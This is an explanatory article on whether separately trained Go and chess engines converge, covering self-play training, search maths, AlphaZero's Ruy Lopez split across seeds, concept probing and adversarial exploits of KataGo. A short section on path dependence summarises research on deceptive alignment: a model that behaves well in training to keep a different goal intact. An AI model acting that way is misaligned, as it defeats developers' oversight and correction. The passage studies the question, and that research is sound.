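# Do independently trained Go and chess engines converge? Shared strategies and shared blind spots

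## How self-play engines are trained and how separate they are

Go and chess engines are computer programs that play those games far better than the best humans. Many learn by self-play, training only on games against themselves. DeepMind, Google's AI company, introduced the modern form of this method in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Other companies and volunteer groups then reimplemented the method, and their engines often develop similar openings, similar internal concepts and, in Go, the same exploitable error involving ring-shaped groups of stones.

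Engines may resemble each other because the game leaves a strong player few good options, or because they share a training method. In some cases one engine has learned from another's games, which makes the resemblance much less interesting. Researchers compare runs to tell these causes apart. A run is one complete training process, from random starting weights to a finished network. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, so two seeds give two runs of the same training method. A result is contingent if another seed could have produced a different one.

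### The AlphaZero training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a board position $s$ and returns two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for each move. The value $v$ estimates the game's result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. They start out random, so the first games of a run are close to random.

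Before each move the engine looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. The search keeps walking down this tree and choosing a move at every step. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced the Go engine KataGo, writes out the rule for that choice. Each candidate move $m$ gets a score, and the search takes the move that scores highest:

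$$\text{score}_m = q_m + 1.1 \times p_m \times \frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_m}$$

Here $q_m$ is the mean value of the positions that the search has examined beneath the move, $p_m$ is the probability that the policy gives the move, $n_m$ is the number of visits to the move, and $n$ is the total for all moves from that position. The factor 1.1 is KataGo's setting, and the term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that have had few visits. If the search has made 100 visits from a position, an untried move with a policy probability of 20% gets a bonus of 2.2. With nine visits, the same move would get a bonus of only 0.22, and further visits would depend mainly on its value. An untried move with a probability of 0.1% gets a bonus of 0.011, so the search will probably never look at it. The search is therefore good at sorting out the moves that the policy already rates as plausible, but much less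 good at finding a strong move that the policy rates as very unlikely.

When the search stops, its visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, which are usually better than the raw policy. The engine picks its move from these, plays both sides to the end of the game, and reads off the result $z$ from the rules. Each position of the game then becomes a training example. Training pushes the policy towards $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the value towards $z$ by lowering the loss

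$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

in which the squared error punishes bad estimates of the result, the logarithm punishes a policy that differs from the search's choices, and the last term keeps the weights small. The updated network plays the next games, and the loop repeats. DeepMind's AlphaZero runs went through 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating games. In chess the network passed Stockfish, the leading conventional program, after about four hours.

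Chance enters this loop through the starting weights, the moves the engine samples from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the positions drawn for training, and the noise mixed into the policy to encourage exploration. In self-play, these accidents also change the dataset, which is fixed in ordinary supervised learning. A network that stops playing an opening also stops producing the games that might have shown the opening to be good. Wu ran into a small version of this problem. Even when the noise turned up a good move, the network's first evaluation of it could be poor, and the search then dropped the move too early to correct that evaluation. KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits on such moves.

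### What the rules settle

Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, meaning that whatever one player gains the other loses, and neither player has hidden information. Every position in such a game has a definite value under best play by both sides. In principle one can compute it backwards from finished games:

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \left[-v^*(s_a)\right]$$

where $s_a$ is the position after move $a$, seen from the opponent's side. In practice nobody can do this for the full games. Go has about $10^{170}$ legal positions and roughly 250 moves to choose from at each turn, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), while KataGo's main 2019 run learned from 241 million positions. The engine's $v$ is an approximation to $v^*$, fitted on the tiny corner of the game that its own play visits.

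A position has only one value, but several moves often achieve it. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, and if so, many opening moves probably keep the draw. Go engines built on AlphaGo Zero's design maximise the chance of winning regardless of the margin, so a player who is well ahead has many moves that are equally good by that measure. Something other than the objective then has to determine which one the engine plays. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, changed the objective to take the margin into account and reported that their engine plays fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, which learned only from wins and losses.

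In a zero-sum game, it matters little which of several optimal strategies a player uses. Each guarantees at least the value of the game against any opponent, so two perfect players with entirely different opening repertoires would still get that value when playing each other.

A few rules of Go matter for the later cases. Two players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, they capture the whole group and remove it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points, or eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both, and a stone played into one eye while the other is open would have no liberties. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it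 captures some of the surrounding stones first. In such fights, each side races to fill the other's liberties, and a player who miscounts them can lose a very large group at once. At the end, players score one point for each intersection they occupy or surround, and the second player gets a bonus, typically 7.5 points.

Liberties also matter for network design. Silver and colleagues observe that the rules of Go rest on adjacency between points, which suits convolutional networks because each layer combines information from a small neighbourhood. This local structure gives the networks an inductive bias, a tendency of an architecture and training method to learn some solutions more readily than others. The bias helps with most of the game, but long groups are harder because their liberties can lie at opposite ends of the board, so the network has to carry the count across many layers.

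### Four kinds of agreement

The word convergence covers four things that need separate evidence: strength, moves, concepts and errors.

Strength is the easiest to measure because the engines can play each other. Wu ran a 400-game match between KataGo and Facebook's engine, ELF OpenGo, and KataGo won 239 games. That is an edge of about 69 Elo rating points, which is small between two engines far above human level. AlphaZero won 60 of 100 games against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days.

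Equal strength is weak evidence that two engines play alike. Researchers compare moves by measuring how often each training run chooses a given opening, and even DeepMind's own chess runs differed over the Ruy Lopez. Similar moves don't establish that two networks use the same concepts, since they could choose the same move through quite different internal computations. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts with probes, simple models that try to read a concept from a network's internal activations, and found many of them.

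I think errors are in principle the most informative of the four, though the data do not yet establish this. Two engines may agree on a good move only because it is good, but if they agree on a bad one, they must share something else, such as an architecture, a training method or a set of games, unless the match is luck. The extreme case is a blind spot, a class of positions that an engine misjudges badly although its play is otherwise superhuman.

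### The engines and their data

DeepMind published its algorithm but not its source code or trained weights. Tanksley and Wunsch (2019), in *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering*, describe how outsiders rebuilt the system from the papers. They argue that rebuilding it confirmed the work better than shared code would have. This seems right, because a hidden bug or trick in DeepMind's program could not have carried over to the copies.

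| Engine | Games it learned from | Code and weights | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind, 2017) | Its own, from random weights | Closed | Convolutional, with 17 input grids |
| AlphaZero (DeepMind, 2017) | Its own, in a separate run for each game | Closed | Close to AlphaGo Zero's |
| ELF OpenGo (Facebook) | Its own; Facebook AI Research (2019) retrained the later model from scratch | Open | 20 blocks of layers, in a format that Leela Zero can load |
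| Minigo (a team using Google's cloud machines) | Its own, over several runs | Open | 20 blocks in the second run |
| Leela Zero (Gian-Carlo Pascutto and volunteers, 2017–2021) | Its own, plus games by ELF OpenGo's networks | Open | Grew from a tiny network to 40 blocks |
| SAI (2019) | Its own on the 9×9 board | Open, adapted from Leela Zero | Leela Zero's with a doubled value output |
| KataGo (David Wu, from 2019) | Its own, with later additions | Open | Convolutional, with whole-board pooling and Go-specific inputs |
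| Fine Art (Tencent) | Not public | Closed | Not public |
| Golaxy (a Chinese research group) | Not public | Closed | Not public |
| Leela Chess Zero (volunteers, from 2018) | Its own; most recent networks learn from the stored games of earlier runs | Open | Convolutional at first, a transformer since 2022 |
| Stockfish | Includes data from Leela Chess Zero | Open | A small network inside a conventional search, since 2020 |

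Several of these engines are less separate than their names suggest. Leela Zero is the clearest example. Morandin and colleagues call it a clean-room implementation of AlphaGo Zero, which is a fair description of the code. But Wu notes in a footnote that Leela Zero also used data from stronger ELF OpenGo networks at various points, which probably made it learn faster than it would have alone. So when a late Leela Zero network and ELF OpenGo prefer the same opening, Leela Zero may have learned it from ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero networks from before ELF OpenGo's release don't have this problem. The influence seems to run only one way, since Facebook retrained ELF OpenGo from scratch.

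SAI is built on Leela Zero's code, so a quirk in that code could appear in both. SAI's 9×9 networks cannot have trained on Leela Zero's games, because Leela Zero trained on the 19×19 board. Minigo used its own data, but its developers kept changing the code during the second run and found a fault in the value output partway through. That run was a separate attempt, but not a clean repetition of DeepMind's method.

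KataGo departs further from DeepMind's design than any other Go engine whose methods are public. Its network's input marks ladders (forced capturing sequences) and stones with one, two or three liberties, and the network learns to predict who will own each point at the end of the game. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) explains that such extra outputs only speed up training and play no part in choosing moves. Wu also borrowed ideas from other engines, but none of their games. The ideas include Leela Zero's practice of starting with a small network and enlarging it, and a search setting from SAI.

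KataGo, however, has had more than one training run. The 19-day run of June 2019 started from random play. A later run, "g170", lasted from December 2019 to June 2020 and passed the June 2019 run within 12 to 14 days, according to the KataGo project's history. The release notes, KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, call g170 a "fresh new major run". The KataGo training site describes the public run that followed as an attempt to resume from the end of g170. The public run began on 28 November 2020, and volunteers have since contributed more than 73 million training games.

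In *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that supported the project, Wu describes a week of extra training on a single famous Go problem, starting from the strongest network of KataGo's second run. The resulting network descends from that run, so it did not learn Go independently. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that since December 2022 the main run has also trained on hand-written positions derived from attacks on ring-shaped groups, so its later networks are no longer products of pure self-play from an empty board. Anyone who reports that "KataGo" shares a habit or an error with another engine should say which network they mean.

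The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 had no neural network. It scored positions with hand-made features, such as pawn structure and king safety, and used a fast conventional search. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network, called an NNUE, to do the scoring. When the Stockfish team announced version 17, it described Leela Chess Zero's open data as "essential for training our NNUE networks". The team didn't say what proportion of the training data came from Leela, so how much Stockfish depends on it is unclear, but agreement between the current versions of the two engines cannot count as two separate discoveries. Agreement between AlphaZero and the 2017 Stockfish is better evidence about chess itself, because they shared neither games nor a way of learning. Human experts had still shaped Stockfish's features, however.

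### How much each comparison can show

If the aim is to find out what is contingent, the available comparisons rank roughly as follows, from strongest to weakest.

1. Two runs of the same code with different seeds and no shared games. Any difference that exceeds measurement noise has to come from chance. The extra AlphaZero runs in chess are of this type.
2. Runs by separate teams with their own code and their own games, such as AlphaGo Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo's 2019 run. A difference here could come from the seed or from the many details that the teams chose differently.
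3. Runs that share code but no games, such as SAI on the small board and a 9×9 run of Leela Zero's original program.
4. Engines that share some games, such as late Leela Zero with ELF OpenGo, or current Stockfish with Leela Chess Zero.
5. A run and its own continuation, such as g170 and the public KataGo run.

Fine Art and Golaxy don't belong on this list. Wu knew of no publication of Golaxy's methods, and without a published account, outsiders can't tell whether an engine found a shared opening independently or copied it.

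Training runs that differ only in their random seed are a clean test of chance, but they cannot separate the effect of the game from the effect of the method. If ten AlphaZero runs all played the same opening, the opening might be best, or AlphaZero's way of learning might favour it. Distinguishing between these explanations requires engines that differ in architecture or training, but comparing them is messier, so the two kinds of evidence have to be read together.

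### Path dependence in AI alignment

Agreement between runs is also relevant to a dispute in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, considers two models that behave equally well throughout training. One has the intended goal, and the other behaves well so that it can get through training with a different goal intact. Since their behaviour is the same, which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias of training. Hubinger considers two accounts of this bias. Under high path dependence, the result depends on the route that training takes, and similar runs can end in very different models. As evidence he cites copies of the language model BERT that generalised differently after the same further training, and reinforcement learning set-ups that succeed on one attempt and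 fail on the next. Under low path dependence, similar runs all end in much the same simple solution. Here he cites grokking, in which a network trained on arithmetic generalises poorly for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm, and research suggesting that gradient descent finds a given solution about as often as random sampling of well-performing networks would. He leaned slightly towards low path dependence but considered both accounts plausible.

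Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. They distinguish variation across seeds from sensitivity to small changes in the set-up, and suspect, without proof, that the two go together. If path dependence is high, a check halfway through training is a good guide to the finished model and an early correction is likely to last, but a second laboratory that follows a safe recipe loosely may get an unsafe model. If it is low, laboratories with similar recipes should get similar models, but early corrections may not last. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which is the case. One commenter objected that the answer probably differs between training processes, and that low path dependence is very hard to establish because one would have to show that two models are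 equivalent on practically all inputs. By that standard, matching openings or equal ratings would be far from sufficient evidence.

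## Chess openings across four AlphaZero training runs

DeepMind trained AlphaZero on chess several times with the same code and settings, changing only the seed. McGrath and colleagues compared the openings from these runs, using three runs for the first move and four for a famous position a few moves later.

Each run lasted a million training steps, somewhat longer than the 2017 run. During self-play the engine made 800 visits before each move, and every 1,000 steps a newer network took over generating games. The engine drew its first 30 moves at random (15 by each side), then played the most-visited move. The percentages below all come from the network's raw policy, so AlphaZero may play different moves when it uses search.

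In chess notation, a square written alone, such as e4, means a pawn moves there, while N stands for a knight and B for a bishop. For example, 1.e4 is a first move by White, and the three dots in 1...e5 mark a reply by Black.

### From random moves to standard openings

White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained network gives each of them a probability of about 5%. The policy stayed close to this for the first 25,000 steps. Then 1.e4 and 1.d4, which both put a pawn in the centre, became standard within about 30,000 steps. The rise of 1.e4 took about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the run. Black's play changed over the same period. The four most familiar of Black's 20 replies to 1.e4 (1...c5, 1...c6, 1...e5 and 1...e6) had a combined probability of 20% at the start and about 80% by step 60,000. After 1.e4 e5, the probabilities of 2.d4 and 2.Nf3 both rose, but 2.d4 fell again almost as quickly.

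McGrath and colleagues suggest that opening preferences took 25,000 steps to emerge because the network first has to learn roughly what the pieces are worth, which it mostly does between steps 10,000 and 30,000. Until then, a good opening gives an advantage that the engine can't turn into wins. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked at games between successive versions from a single run before he had seen the other results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces in bad exchanges, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of material. The later version won all 100 of their games.

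The timing of the jump depends partly on the training set-up. McGrath and colleagues point out that it would come earlier or later if new networks took over self-play at a different rate. All the runs used the same schedule, so we can learn little about chess from the jump's shared timing.

To measure how far the policy narrowed, they computed its entropy for the first move,

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a$$

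where $p_a$ is the probability of move $a$. An even choice among $k$ moves has an entropy of $\log_2 k$ bits, so $2^H$ gives an effective number of moves. The entropy started at 4.32 bits, which is 20 moves, and ended at 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in the three runs, or about 7, 7 and 8 moves.

The runs therefore became about equally selective, but entropy can't show whether they selected the same moves. A policy that splits its probability evenly among seven good moves has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly among seven bad ones. Some of the remaining spread comes from the noise and random draws in self-play, which leave a little probability on every move. McGrath and colleagues also warn against reading much into a late swing towards 1.d4, because the training games were quick and deliberately random.

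The earlier AlphaZero run of 2017 provides better evidence that the runs agree on which openings are playable. Silver and colleagues looked at the 12 openings that humans had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had discovered and frequently played each of them during self-play. This agreement is fairly loose, since an opening can be frequent for part of a run without ending up as the network's main choice.

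### Replies to the Ruy Lopez

The Ruy Lopez is one of the oldest and most heavily analysed openings in chess. It begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bb5, when White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's central pawn. Black has two main replies. The traditional 3...a6 attacks the bishop, prompting White to take the knight or retreat, while 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, attacks White's central pawn instead. McGrath and colleagues report the policy of four runs after a million training steps. The last two columns of this table are sums and remainders calculated from their figures.

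| Run | 3...a6 | 3...Nf6 (Berlin Defence) | 3...Bc5 | 3...a6 and 3...Nf6 together | All other replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 89.2% | 5.5% | 0.7% | 94.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 2.0% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 94.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 4.6% | 88.9% | 1.3% | 93.5% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 85.8% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 93.5% | 5.2% |

Runs 1 and 4 settled on 3...a6, and runs 2 and 3 on the Berlin. The distance between two policies can be measured as the amount of probability that must be moved to turn one into the other. With all other replies grouped into one category, this distance is about 3 percentage points between runs 1 and 4, about 4 between runs 2 and 3, and 81 to 87 between runs from different pairs.

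The four runs agree closely on which moves deserve consideration. Each puts about 94% of its probability on the same two of the 30 legal replies, though the runs differ on which of those two to play. Each gives only about 1% to 3...Bc5, a respectable move that humans do play.

McGrath and colleagues say it isn't surprising that either reply can end up preferred, because there is no major difference between the two in opening theory. In the 2022 journal version, they also argue in the other direction, using the split as further evidence for the human opinion that neither reply is clearly better. I would give this second argument only modest weight, since a run could also get stuck on a slightly worse reply. The split does show that the difference is too small, or too hard to find, for this training method to lead to the same preference every time.

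The Ruy Lopez is also a selected example, since the journal version reports many positions where preferences changed from run to run but describes only this one in detail. The supplementary plots compare four seeds at several other points, including the starting position and the French Defence (1.e4 e6). The plots show only moves that a human has played at least once, so a habit entirely new to chess would not appear in them.

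If the two replies are about equally good, one might expect each network to split its probability between them, but all four networks put more than 85% on one reply. McGrath and colleagues also remark on this.

### How the search settles a tie

The search rule offers a likely explanation. Suppose the search gives moves $a$ and $b$ the same value $q$. Writing $C$ for the constant in the rule (1.1 in KataGo) and $N$ for the total number of visits, the next visit goes to whichever of these is higher:

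$$q + C\,p_a\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_a} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q + C\,p_b\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_b}$$

The terms $q$, $C$ and $\sqrt{N}$ are the same on both sides, so only $p_a/(1+n_a)$ and $p_b/(1+n_b)$ matter. Every visit to $a$ lowers the first ratio, until the second is higher and $b$ gets a visit. The search therefore keeps the two ratios nearly equal, which means that

$$\frac{1+n_a}{1+n_b} \approx \frac{p_a}{p_b}$$

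If the policy favours $a$ by nine to one, the visits also split about nine to one, so training on them leaves the policy about where it was. An even split would persist in the same way, so the rule doesn't tend to bring a lopsided policy back to even.

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, worked out the general case. They showed that AlphaZero's visit shares approximate the solution to an optimisation problem, which rewards high estimated value and penalises distance from the current policy. The solution is

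$$\bar{\pi}_a = \lambda\,\frac{p_a}{\alpha - q_a}, \qquad \lambda = C\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A| + N}$$

where $|A|$ is the number of legal moves and $\alpha$ is whatever constant makes the shares add up to 1. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) gives a simple way to read this: it is essentially the distribution that makes the search scores of all moves equal. If every move has the same value, the denominator is the same for all of them and $\bar{\pi}$ is just the existing policy. If only two moves tie and the rest are worse, the two still share their visits in the ratio $p_a/p_b$, which agrees with the short derivation above.

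Visit counts are whole numbers, so they only approximate this solution. Grill and colleagues bound the error at $(|A|-1)/(|A|+N)$, under the simplifying assumption that the solution stays fixed during the search. With 30 legal replies to the Ruy Lopez and 800 visits, the error is at most 3.5 percentage points. They also tried the exact solution as a training target in the video game Ms Pacman. It helped considerably with 5 simulations per move but made no noticeable difference with 50, so the approximation is probably good enough with 800.

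Neither Grill and colleagues nor McGrath and colleagues apply this result to the split over the Ruy Lopez. The following is an inference from their formulas and settings, using KataGo's constant in place of AlphaZero's.

Small differences in value matter a lot in this set-up. With 800 visits and 30 legal moves, $\lambda$ is about 0.037. Suppose the policy splits evenly between two moves, and the search rates one of them 0.01 higher on the scale from −1 to +1, which is half a percentage point of expected score, counting a draw as half a win. One search turns the even split into roughly 57 to 43. Training moves the policy towards that split, the next search starts from the new policy, and the preference grows. A small error in the value estimate can therefore decide which move the run comes to prefer, if the error lasts for a while. Such errors are likely early in a run, when the network can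 hardly evaluate the positions after either move.

The exploration noise pulls the other way. Assume that it works in the usual manner, with the search using 75% of the policy and 25% random noise. Averaged over many games, the noise adds the same amount to every move, which helps a neglected move proportionally more than a popular one. Writing $\varepsilon$ for the 25%, the preference stops changing when

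$$p_a = \lambda\,\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon/|A|}{\alpha - q_a}$$

and the same holds for $b$. Solving each equation for its $q$ and subtracting gives

$$q_a - q_b = \lambda\,\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}\left(\frac{1}{p_b} - \frac{1}{p_a}\right)$$

If the values were exactly equal, the noise would slowly even out the policy over a long run. For the percentages in the table to be stable, each run's search must keep rating its preferred move higher by between 0.004 and 0.015, or about 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points of expected score. These figures are rough, because they replace random noise with its average and assume that the policy had finished changing. But they suggest that the values were not exactly equal. Each run probably had a tiny, lasting difference in its value estimates, which the search amplified into a preference of ten to one or more.

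Two runs must then rank the replies wrongly, or all four if the replies are exactly equal. Each run's ranking could still match the results of its own games. A network that almost always answers with the Berlin trains on many more Berlin positions, and probably plays them better than the positions after 3...a6. Its value estimates reflect the results of its own games, so the Berlin may score better partly because the network prefers it, and those better scores then reinforce the preference.

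Checking such small differences directly would take many games. If 60% of games end in draws, detecting a difference of half a percentage point between two replies takes about 32,000 games with each, even at the modest standard of two standard errors. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with much weaker play, using versions of Stockfish limited to a set strength. One test compared 270 games that began with 1.d3, a timid pawn move, with 2,430 games that began with other moves. The odds ratio was 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 1.16, so the test could not establish even that 1.d3 differed from the other moves.

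An experiment that needs less compute would be to copy a run at, say, step 50,000 and continue it several times with different random numbers. If every copy ended up with the same reply, the chance event that decided it must have happened before the copying. According to the journal version, the preference formed early and quickly. In the run it follows in detail, the Berlin became the dominant reply after around 100,000 steps.

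### Human opening history

Human players arrived at the same openings by expanding their range of first moves, whereas AlphaZero started with all 20 and narrowed them down. McGrath and colleagues measured first moves in a large database of human games dating back to one played in Valencia in 1475. In the 135 games from before 1800, almost everyone opened with 1.e4, and the entropy of first moves was only 0.33 bits, or 1.3 effective moves. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, or 3.7 effective moves, as 1.d4, 1.c4 and 1.Nf3 became more popular.

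The two sets of figures measure somewhat different things. The human figures pool many players, each of whom could have a single favourite first move, while AlphaZero's describe one network whose training included deliberate noise. They therefore don't show that AlphaZero considers twice as many first moves playable as a modern grandmaster does. McGrath and colleagues add that the human records mostly come from relatively expert players, whereas AlphaZero's history includes its beginner games. They leave open why the trends are opposite.

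Human theorists long rated the Berlin Defence slightly below 3...a6. It became one of Black's most fashionable ways to equalise after Kramnik championed it at the highest level and others worked out how to play the resulting positions. Runs 2 and 3 settled on the Berlin without first favouring 3...a6, while runs 1 and 4 ended up preferring 3...a6.

This makes me doubt that the order in which humans took up the two replies is good evidence of their quality. Human chess has only one history, and players study each other's openings, so a preference can reinforce itself there too, though by a different mechanism than in AlphaZero. With only the human record, one could easily have mistaken the long dominance of 3...a6 for a consequence of the game itself.

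### More seeds and other engines

Four runs are enough to show that both outcomes occur, but not how often. If each run has the same chance of settling on the Berlin, a result of two out of four gives a 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 7% to 93%. A chance near either end would mean that the game or the training method strongly favours one reply and that these four seeds were unusual. No later study repeating the comparison with more seeds was found, though one may exist.

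Leela Chess Zero is a natural place to look for more evidence, because the project has completed several reinforcement learning runs and its older networks are free to download. However, its documented results are mostly about strength, and we found no run-by-run comparison of its opening preferences. Tournament results are a poor substitute because the organisers of the main engine championship often choose the openings. Those games show how well Leela plays a line, but not whether it would have chosen it.

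The comparison would need networks that started from random weights and trained only on their own games, because networks trained on the stored games of earlier runs could have inherited a preference for 3...a6 or the Berlin. Checking each network's policy after 3.Bb5 would take very little computing, since it needs no search. The runs differ in settings and network size, so a split among them would not isolate the effect of the random seed as cleanly as DeepMind's four runs do. If all the networks chose the same reply, that would be a reason to suspect that the two replies are less equal than AlphaZero's split suggests.

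## Chess concepts inside independently trained networks

AlphaZero runs that differ on the Ruy Lopez could still evaluate positions using the same concepts, such as material, king safety or mobility (how freely the pieces can move). Researchers look for these concepts in a network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

### How a probe reads a concept

McGrath and colleagues treat a concept as any function $c$ that turns a position into a number. For example, one returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation function, which uses hand-made features, and programmed 116 more.

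AlphaZero's chess network has 20 blocks of layers, and each block puts out 256 numbers per square, or 16,384 in total. Call these numbers $z_d$ for block $d$. A linear probe tries to recover the concept from a weighted sum of them:

$$g(z_d) = \mathbf{w}^\top z_d + b$$

Fitting the probe means choosing the weights that minimise

$$\big(g(z_d) - c\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert\mathbf{w}\rVert_1$$

averaged over many positions. The second term charges for the absolute size of every weight, which drives most of them to zero and makes the probe sparse. For yes-or-no concepts, a logistic function squeezes the sum into a probability. The chess network itself stays frozen throughout, and each combination of concept, block and training step gets its own probe.

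For a concept with a numerical value, the probe's score on new positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (c_i - g_i)^2}{\sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the concept's average. A probe that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. At 0.75, the typical error is half as large as the concept's own spread. Yes-or-no concepts get a rescaled accuracy on which coin-tossing scores 0. The positions came from 100,000 human games, with up to 100,000 positions for fitting each probe and 30,000 for testing it.

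A high score would mean little if the concept were easy to read from the board itself, so McGrath and colleagues also probed the raw input. They probed an untrained network to test whether a large random transformation of the board was enough to produce a high score. They also fitted probes to random labels, and these scored zero everywhere, so the probes were not simply memorising.

### What AlphaZero's network learned

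For many concepts, the scores stayed low at every depth until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly through the first blocks and usually levelled off by the tenth. From 64,000 steps, a probe placed after ten blocks could predict Stockfish 8's overall evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75. AlphaZero was trained without human games or Stockfish evaluations, so copying can't explain the match.

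The network can't add information about a position beyond what the board already contains. Training changes how easily a simple formula can extract that information, which is all the probe measures. The probe does not show that the network uses the concept to choose moves.

AlphaZero's concepts also didn't keep getting closer to Stockfish's. The score for Stockfish's measure of threats rose and then fell as AlphaZero became stronger. After 100,000 training steps, one of Stockfish's material scores became harder to read from the later blocks. Stockfish's rough formulas may no longer describe how a much stronger player evaluates positions. Some concepts never became readable, although a linear probe would miss a concept that the network stores nonlinearly.

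A second kind of regression explains the network's value output instead of its internal activations, which brings it closer to showing which concepts the network uses. McGrath and colleagues predicted the value from the difference between the two sides' counts of each piece type, so the fitted weights are the network's implied piece values. After about 128,000 training steps, these settled close to the conventional values of 1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. When they used Stockfish's broader concepts as predictors, material mattered first, and king safety and mobility gained weight later in training.

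Part of this agreement follows from the rules. A queen can make every move that a rook or a bishop can, so any competent player will value it above both. The ratios follow less obviously from the rules. Players normally learn from experience that a rook is worth about five pawns, and AlphaZero arrived at much the same figure from its own experience. The order in which the concepts gained influence also makes sense, since a safe king is of little use to a player who keeps losing pieces.

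### The repeat on a second run

McGrath and colleagues repeated the probes on a run with a different seed. Their supplement has twelve figures for each run, which plot what a probe can read at each block and training step. They report differences between the two runs in openings but none in concepts. They don't measure how closely the plots match, so readers have to compare them by eye.

How much would two runs have to agree if a probe could read the same concept from both? Let $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ be the correlations between each probe's output and the concept. The correlation between the two outputs must then be at least

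$$\rho_1\rho_2 - \sqrt{(1-\rho_1^2)(1-\rho_2^2)}$$

If $r^2$ is 0.75 in both runs, each $\rho$ is at least 0.87 and the formula gives 0.5. If $r^2$ is 0.9, it gives 0.8. If $r^2$ is only 0.5, the guarantee drops to zero, because each probe could be picking up a different half of the concept. So a high score in both runs implies that the networks share something, but only along one direction out of 16,384 in each network, and the rest could be quite different.

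One repeat is also weak evidence for any single concept. If a concept appears in both of two runs, the true share of runs that develop it could still be as low as 22%, at 95% confidence. The evidence is stronger for the whole collection, since dozens of concepts are unlikely to recur by luck. But many chess concepts overlap and may develop together once the network can count material, so they don't count as dozens of independent tests.

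Agreement between the two runs fits the idea of natural abstractions, that different learners tend to arrive at the same useful concepts. But it is weak evidence for that idea, because the runs used the same program with different random seeds.

*Evaluation beyond Task Performance*, a study by Lovering, Forde and colleagues from around the same time, extends the evidence to the board game Hex. Two players take turns filling six-sided cells, and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. The study examined AlphaZero-style agents that another researcher had trained, and its supplement covers several architectures. Because a probe alone can't show whether an agent acts on a concept it encodes, the researchers also used behavioural tests, which check whether the agent's moves are consistent with the concept.

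In a study of Hex agents, tree search discovered concepts before the network learned to encode them. This is expected, because the policy learns to imitate the search. Search can find that a pattern wins by playing it out, and the network then learns to recognise the pattern without doing so. If chess works in the same way, two runs may learn similar concepts because similar searches keep revealing the same facts about the game. The Hex agents also often wasted moves, which fits an objective that rewards winning regardless of how long it takes.

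### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the AlphaZero probe's estimate differed most from Stockfish 8's overall evaluation. In twelve of them the probe's estimate was more favourable to White, and in all twelve White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula scores the board with the queen still on it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to have already allowed for the capture.

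Erik Jenner and colleagues tested for this kind of look-ahead much more directly in 2024, using a network from Leela Chess Zero. The network is a 15-layer transformer, an architecture in which every square can exchange information with every other square through parts called attention heads. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the three experiments, all on puzzles with a single best line of play:

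- In the first, Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly, for example by removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered version into the original and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell. The squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects.
- In the second, they cut a single attention link, which carries information from the square where the player's next move will land back to the square of the current move. This also had an outsized effect.
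- In the third, they fitted a probe that scores pairs of squares, and it could predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

Unlike ordinary probing, the first two experiments show that the network uses the information, because changing that information inside the network changed its preferred moves.

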